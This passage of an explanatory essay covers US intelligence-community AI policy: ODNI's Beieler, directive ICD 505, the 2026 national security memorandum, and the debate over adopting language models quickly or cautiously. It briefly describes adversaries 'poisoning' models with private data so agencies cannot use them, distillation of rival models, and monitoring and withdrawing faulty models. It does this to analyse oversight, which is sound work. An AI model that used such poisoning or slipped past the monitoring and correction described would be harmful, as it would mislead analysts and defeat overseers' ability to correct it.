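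In March 2024 ODNI signed an agreement with the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military. MeriTalk (2024) reported that the two would pool their expertise and contacts to find emerging technologies useful for intelligence. Beieler and the unit's director, Doug Beck, led a panel on the agreement at the South by Southwest festival in Texas, according to the Defense Innovation Unit (2024).

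In his INSA keynote in April, Beieler said the community was updating its procurement policies so that it could move quickly with both large and small companies, ClearanceJobs reported. "We can't always identify where we'll be two years from now," he said, but the community could be flexible enough to pivot. The CIA's Nand Mulchandani gave Bajak a practical reason for flexibility when he said his agency was trying all the major models without committing to one, partly because they kept overtaking each other.

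An agency can buy a language model quickly and still deploy it carefully, because signing a contract doesn't oblige it to give the model to everyone. It could buy a model in a month, let 20 analysts try it on newspaper articles, and use it on secret reports only after testing it.

Flexible plans only partly address his own warning. They let an agency switch to a better model when one comes along, but they help much less if the agency discovers that its old model has been misleading analysts for two years, because switching doesn't correct what those analysts wrote.

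### The rules he was drafting

Beieler's main tool for managing the pace was the directive that he and the Chief AI Officer Council were preparing. In DefenseScoop's *IC preparing its own tailor-made artificial intelligence policy*, his colleague Michaela Mesquite, then acting chief of ODNI's AIM group, said the directive had to come first and that "everything hangs off of that", meaning the more detailed standards and guidance.

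This helps explain why Beieler wanted to start at a "very high level". He said at the AI expo in May that the community did not want to be "dictatorial" while it was still working much of this out, according to The Washington Times (2024). For instance, a broad rule might tell agencies to test their translation models but let people who know the language set the pass mark. But an agency in a hurry can satisfy such a rule with a very easy test.

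By August he was more specific, telling The Washington Times that agencies should have robust testing and documentation, and standards for protecting civil liberties and privacy. The directive would also cover monitoring models after deployment. He called these good governance practices "regardless of [the] political landscape", and intended them to last under whoever ran the government the following year.

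Congress had already decided much of the content. The annual defence act that President Biden signed in December 2023 required the director of national intelligence to set minimum performance guidelines for AI models. It also required documentation of training data and of AI bought from outside suppliers, and guidance on using models trained by others.

The most forward-looking requirement is in the U.S. Code and concerns "dependencies", the other systems that a change to a model might affect. Suppose an agency retrains a translation model, and the new version renders a militia's name differently. A separate program that searches the translations for the old name will miss every new report about the militia. The agency can prevent this only if it knows the program relies on the model.

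The law gave the director a year to issue the policies and called for annual reviews, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*. Beieler said in May that the intelligence community was not forecasting a release date. Avril Haines signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, nearly four weeks late and three days before the change of administration. Beieler had left months earlier, so the final text may differ from what he would have written.

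### What ICD 505 requires

The directive covers all the subjects he named, though it is firmer on some than on others. ODNI requires each agency to evaluate an AI system before accepting it for a particular use, and to keep testing it for "unexpected performance shifts". But the agency can choose how often to test, and the directive sets no minimum score. In December 2025 Congress ordered testing standards, which suggests that it considered the testing rules unfinished.

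The documentation rules require agencies to record every model in a central registry, and require the community's chief data officer to set minimum standards for documenting training data. Agencies must also audit their AI periodically.

The directive requires agencies to protect civil liberties by assessing the impact of their AI and setting up ways to report misuse, anonymously where appropriate. ODNI's civil liberties officer must report to the director at least once a year. The directive leaves the hardest question, how to handle data on US persons, to later guidance.

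ODNI had started on that in autumn 2024 with interim guidance on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include most language models. AGORA's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* (2024) lists the guidance's main requirements as lawful acquisition, safeguards for information on US persons and regular reviews. In *The Collection Fallacy*, Feldman (2026) calls the guidance an important first step because it was the first attempt to apply the existing intelligence rules to such models. Those rules were designed for databases, and Feldman argues that they fit models poorly.

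The directive also requires the monitoring after deployment that Beieler promised. Agencies must tell users how to report poor performance, respond to those reports, and oversee each system until it is retired. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice before making a change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work.

The directive gives agencies some leeway. An agency can waive the minimum risk practices for itself and only has to report the waiver to the community's chief AI officer within three days. Most of the directive also doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

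ODNI's directive also requires the intelligence community to govern AI so as to "accelerate and increase its adoption" while following the law and ethical standards, and it gives the chief AI officer the same task. This fits Beieler's view that good rules and quick procurement belong together. But the directive sets no target or date for adoption, so it would be hard to show that an agency had failed to comply.

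### Did the rules outlast the change of government?

The new administration at first left the main provisions in place, with a technical amendment that removed references to ODNI's diversity office.

The more serious change came on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It rescinded Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". ICD 505 relies heavily on Biden's memorandum. It directs the chief AI officer to base the community's risk rules on the restrictions and minimum practices in that memorandum and its companion framework.

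ICD 505 probably remains in force. ODNI still lists it among its directives, and its legal authority comes from acts of Congress and an older executive order. Trump's memorandum also instructs agencies to update their existing policies once new guidance is out, which would make little sense if all those policies had already lapsed. But until ODNI revises it, part of the directive refers agencies to restrictions the president has withdrawn.

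Much of what Beieler called good governance is also in the new memorandum, which requires testing, respect for civil liberties and yearly reviews of guidance. It also requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The emphasis is different, though. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says Biden's memorandum burdened AI adoption, and Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting advanced models too slowly.

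Outside observers disagree about how much protection is left. EPIC, a privacy group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) considers the memorandum together with an AI security order from the same week and sees a more cautious stance than the administration took in 2025. Both views are reasonable, since the memorandum is looser than Biden's but still sets some rules, and a lot depends on the detailed policies it orders.

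ODNI is also working on a separate framework. In March 2026 it announced that it was developing policy, governance and standards to speed up AI adoption "for cybersecurity and other critical technology" (*DNI Gabbard Announces Largest-Ever Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Investment and Modernization Effort*, 2026). Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to modernise networks and hunt for intruders. Neither account mentions language models that summarise reports for analysts, so the framework looks more like an addition to ICD 505 than a replacement. ODNI was still developing it in August (Host, *Inside ODNI’s Push to Modernize IC Technology*, 2026).

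### The race with China

Beieler believed the United States was ahead in AI. He told The Washington Times in August 2024 that the country had the strongest laboratories and universities and attracted talented people from abroad, including many leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic. But he admitted that the lead was hard to measure, and he did not think it was secure, because he thought an advantage in software could pass to a rival from one day to the next.

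Later events support his caution about the lead. In April 2026, the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to Government Executive. Distillation means sending many questions to someone else's model and training a rival on the answers, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

He also argued that censorship holds authoritarian countries back. Researchers who have to stop a model from offending the government have less time for other work, and he called stopping it "a very hard research problem in and of itself". It is hard because a model can express a forbidden fact in countless ways. But American companies also work hard to stop their models from helping people make weapons, so they face some of the same burden. He did not estimate how much censorship slows anyone down.

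His remarks on China leave open how fast agencies should move. A country that is ahead can be careful, but it has reason to hurry if it could lose its lead overnight. The lead he described also belonged mainly to companies and universities. An intelligence agency benefits only if it uses what they produce, and its analysts could be working with a three-year-old model while the public can buy access to a better one.

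### The case for moving faster

That gap worried the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), the think tank that held the expo where Beieler spoke. SCSP's *Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2023) urged agencies to move beyond small trials and put generative AI to use across each organisation within two years. It called for a community-wide directive by 1 March 2024, more than ten months before Haines signed one. It argued mainly that agencies should not wait for every question to be settled, because they need experience with the models to train their staff and write sensible policies.

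SCSP also took a very different view of personal data. Beieler's remark about deletion helped explain why the community was moving carefully. SCSP wanted ODNI to obtain permission for agencies to use models that contain such data, through exemptions if necessary. Otherwise, it warned, adversaries could "poison" models with private data to prevent agencies from using them. This is a good objection to any rule that bans a model over a single forbidden record, because an adversary could trigger the ban by putting a few Americans' medical files online. But the model could still reveal the data even if an exemption made it lawful to hold.

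Bajak describes a case that suggests what agencies might lose by waiting. In a 2019 operation against Chinese fentanyl trafficking, AI from the contractor Rhombus Power was compared with human analysts working alone. It found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. But these figures count suspects, and a system can find more suspects by flagging more innocent people. Rhombus Power later forecast Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, with 80% certainty. That is impressive, but one successful forecast is little evidence of how many false alarms such a system raises.

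In June 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe made the most forceful case for speed. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*, Ratcliffe (2026) said that the agency used to take up to 24 months to acquire a new technology and at least nine more to check its security, by which time the technology was out of date. The CIA now aimed to complete most acquisitions within six months, and had made nearly 400 in half a year. He said there was no risk-free approach to wait for, so the agency would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go."

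He is right that delay has risks too. While an agency spends three years approving a model, its analysts may be using an older one that makes more mistakes. But the 400 acquisitions show how fast the CIA buys, which Beieler also wanted to improve, not whether the purchases worked. Insurance Journal (2026) also points out that Trump's memorandum, which was broadly in line with the speech, doesn't directly specify how much human involvement AI tools require. Ratcliffe said only that people would still make the decisions.

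### The case for more caution

Zachery Tyson Brown, a former defence intelligence officer, told Bajak that agencies would invite disaster if they adopted generative AI too quickly or too completely. He said that the models predict rather than reason, and that their designers can't fully explain how they work.

The claim about reasoning is much less plausible now that models prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. The point about explanation is stronger, because a judgment about whether a general is bluffing can't be checked line by line the way a proof can. "Too completely" is also a useful warning, because an agency that has let its linguists go can't easily return to human translation when the software fails.

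William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, worried that the technology would disappoint. He recalled that the military and intelligence agencies had promoted earlier "miracle weapons" that fell short, from the electronic battlefield in Vietnam to the Star Wars missile defence programme. He also worried that agencies would abuse the new technology, leading to unlawful surveillance or more civilian deaths.

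The kind of testing Beieler wanted should catch many disappointing models, but a model that accurately reads millions of private messages would pass every performance test and still endanger civil liberties. Preventing the abuse Hartung worries about therefore depends much more on ICD 505's rules on data, misuse and audits than on its rules on testing.

### Can an agency notice a mistake and undo it in time?

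Ratcliffe's plan to correct course works only if the CIA finds its mistakes early enough. Beieler feared that agencies would take years to find them, so the two disagree mostly about how soon errors would be discovered.

The best argument for learning through use is that wider deployment can reveal a fault much sooner without doing more harm. Suppose a model spoils one report in every 1,000, and readers recognise one in ten of the spoiled reports. If 50 analysts each write two reports a week with the model, readers will take about 100 weeks on average to discover the problem. With 5,000 analysts, they will take about a week. In both cases, the model spoils about ten reports before anyone notices.

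Now suppose readers can recognise a bad report only three months after it appears, once events have proved it wrong. During those three months, the 5,000 analysts will produce another 130 spoiled reports, and the 50 analysts only one or two. The small trial is now much safer, though still very slow to reveal the fault.

Agencies can reasonably adopt language models quickly for software code, where mistakes usually show up soon, but should move more slowly with forecasts and summaries of secret reports. Tests on archived cases would reveal mistakes sooner, but they wouldn't help much with personal data hidden in a model, which may not come to light until someone happens to ask the right question.

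Agencies also need to be able to withdraw a model once they find a fault. In 2026, the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's tools for a different reason, the company's refusal to loosen its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons (Government Executive, 2026). An agency can follow such an order only if it knows where it uses the model and has something to replace it with. The 2023 act's rules on dependencies and ICD 505's registry help agencies track where they use a model, and Trump's call for multiple suppliers helps ensure they have a replacement.

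The White House memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects agencies from a supplier cutting them off during a war, but it could also slow corrections, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault may have to wait for permission to fix it.

Even after an agency withdraws the model, the reports that analysts wrote with its help remain. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the intelligence they receive, unless secrecy prevents it. But the label doesn't have to name the model, so if most reports are labeled, the labels will do little to show which reports need correcting.
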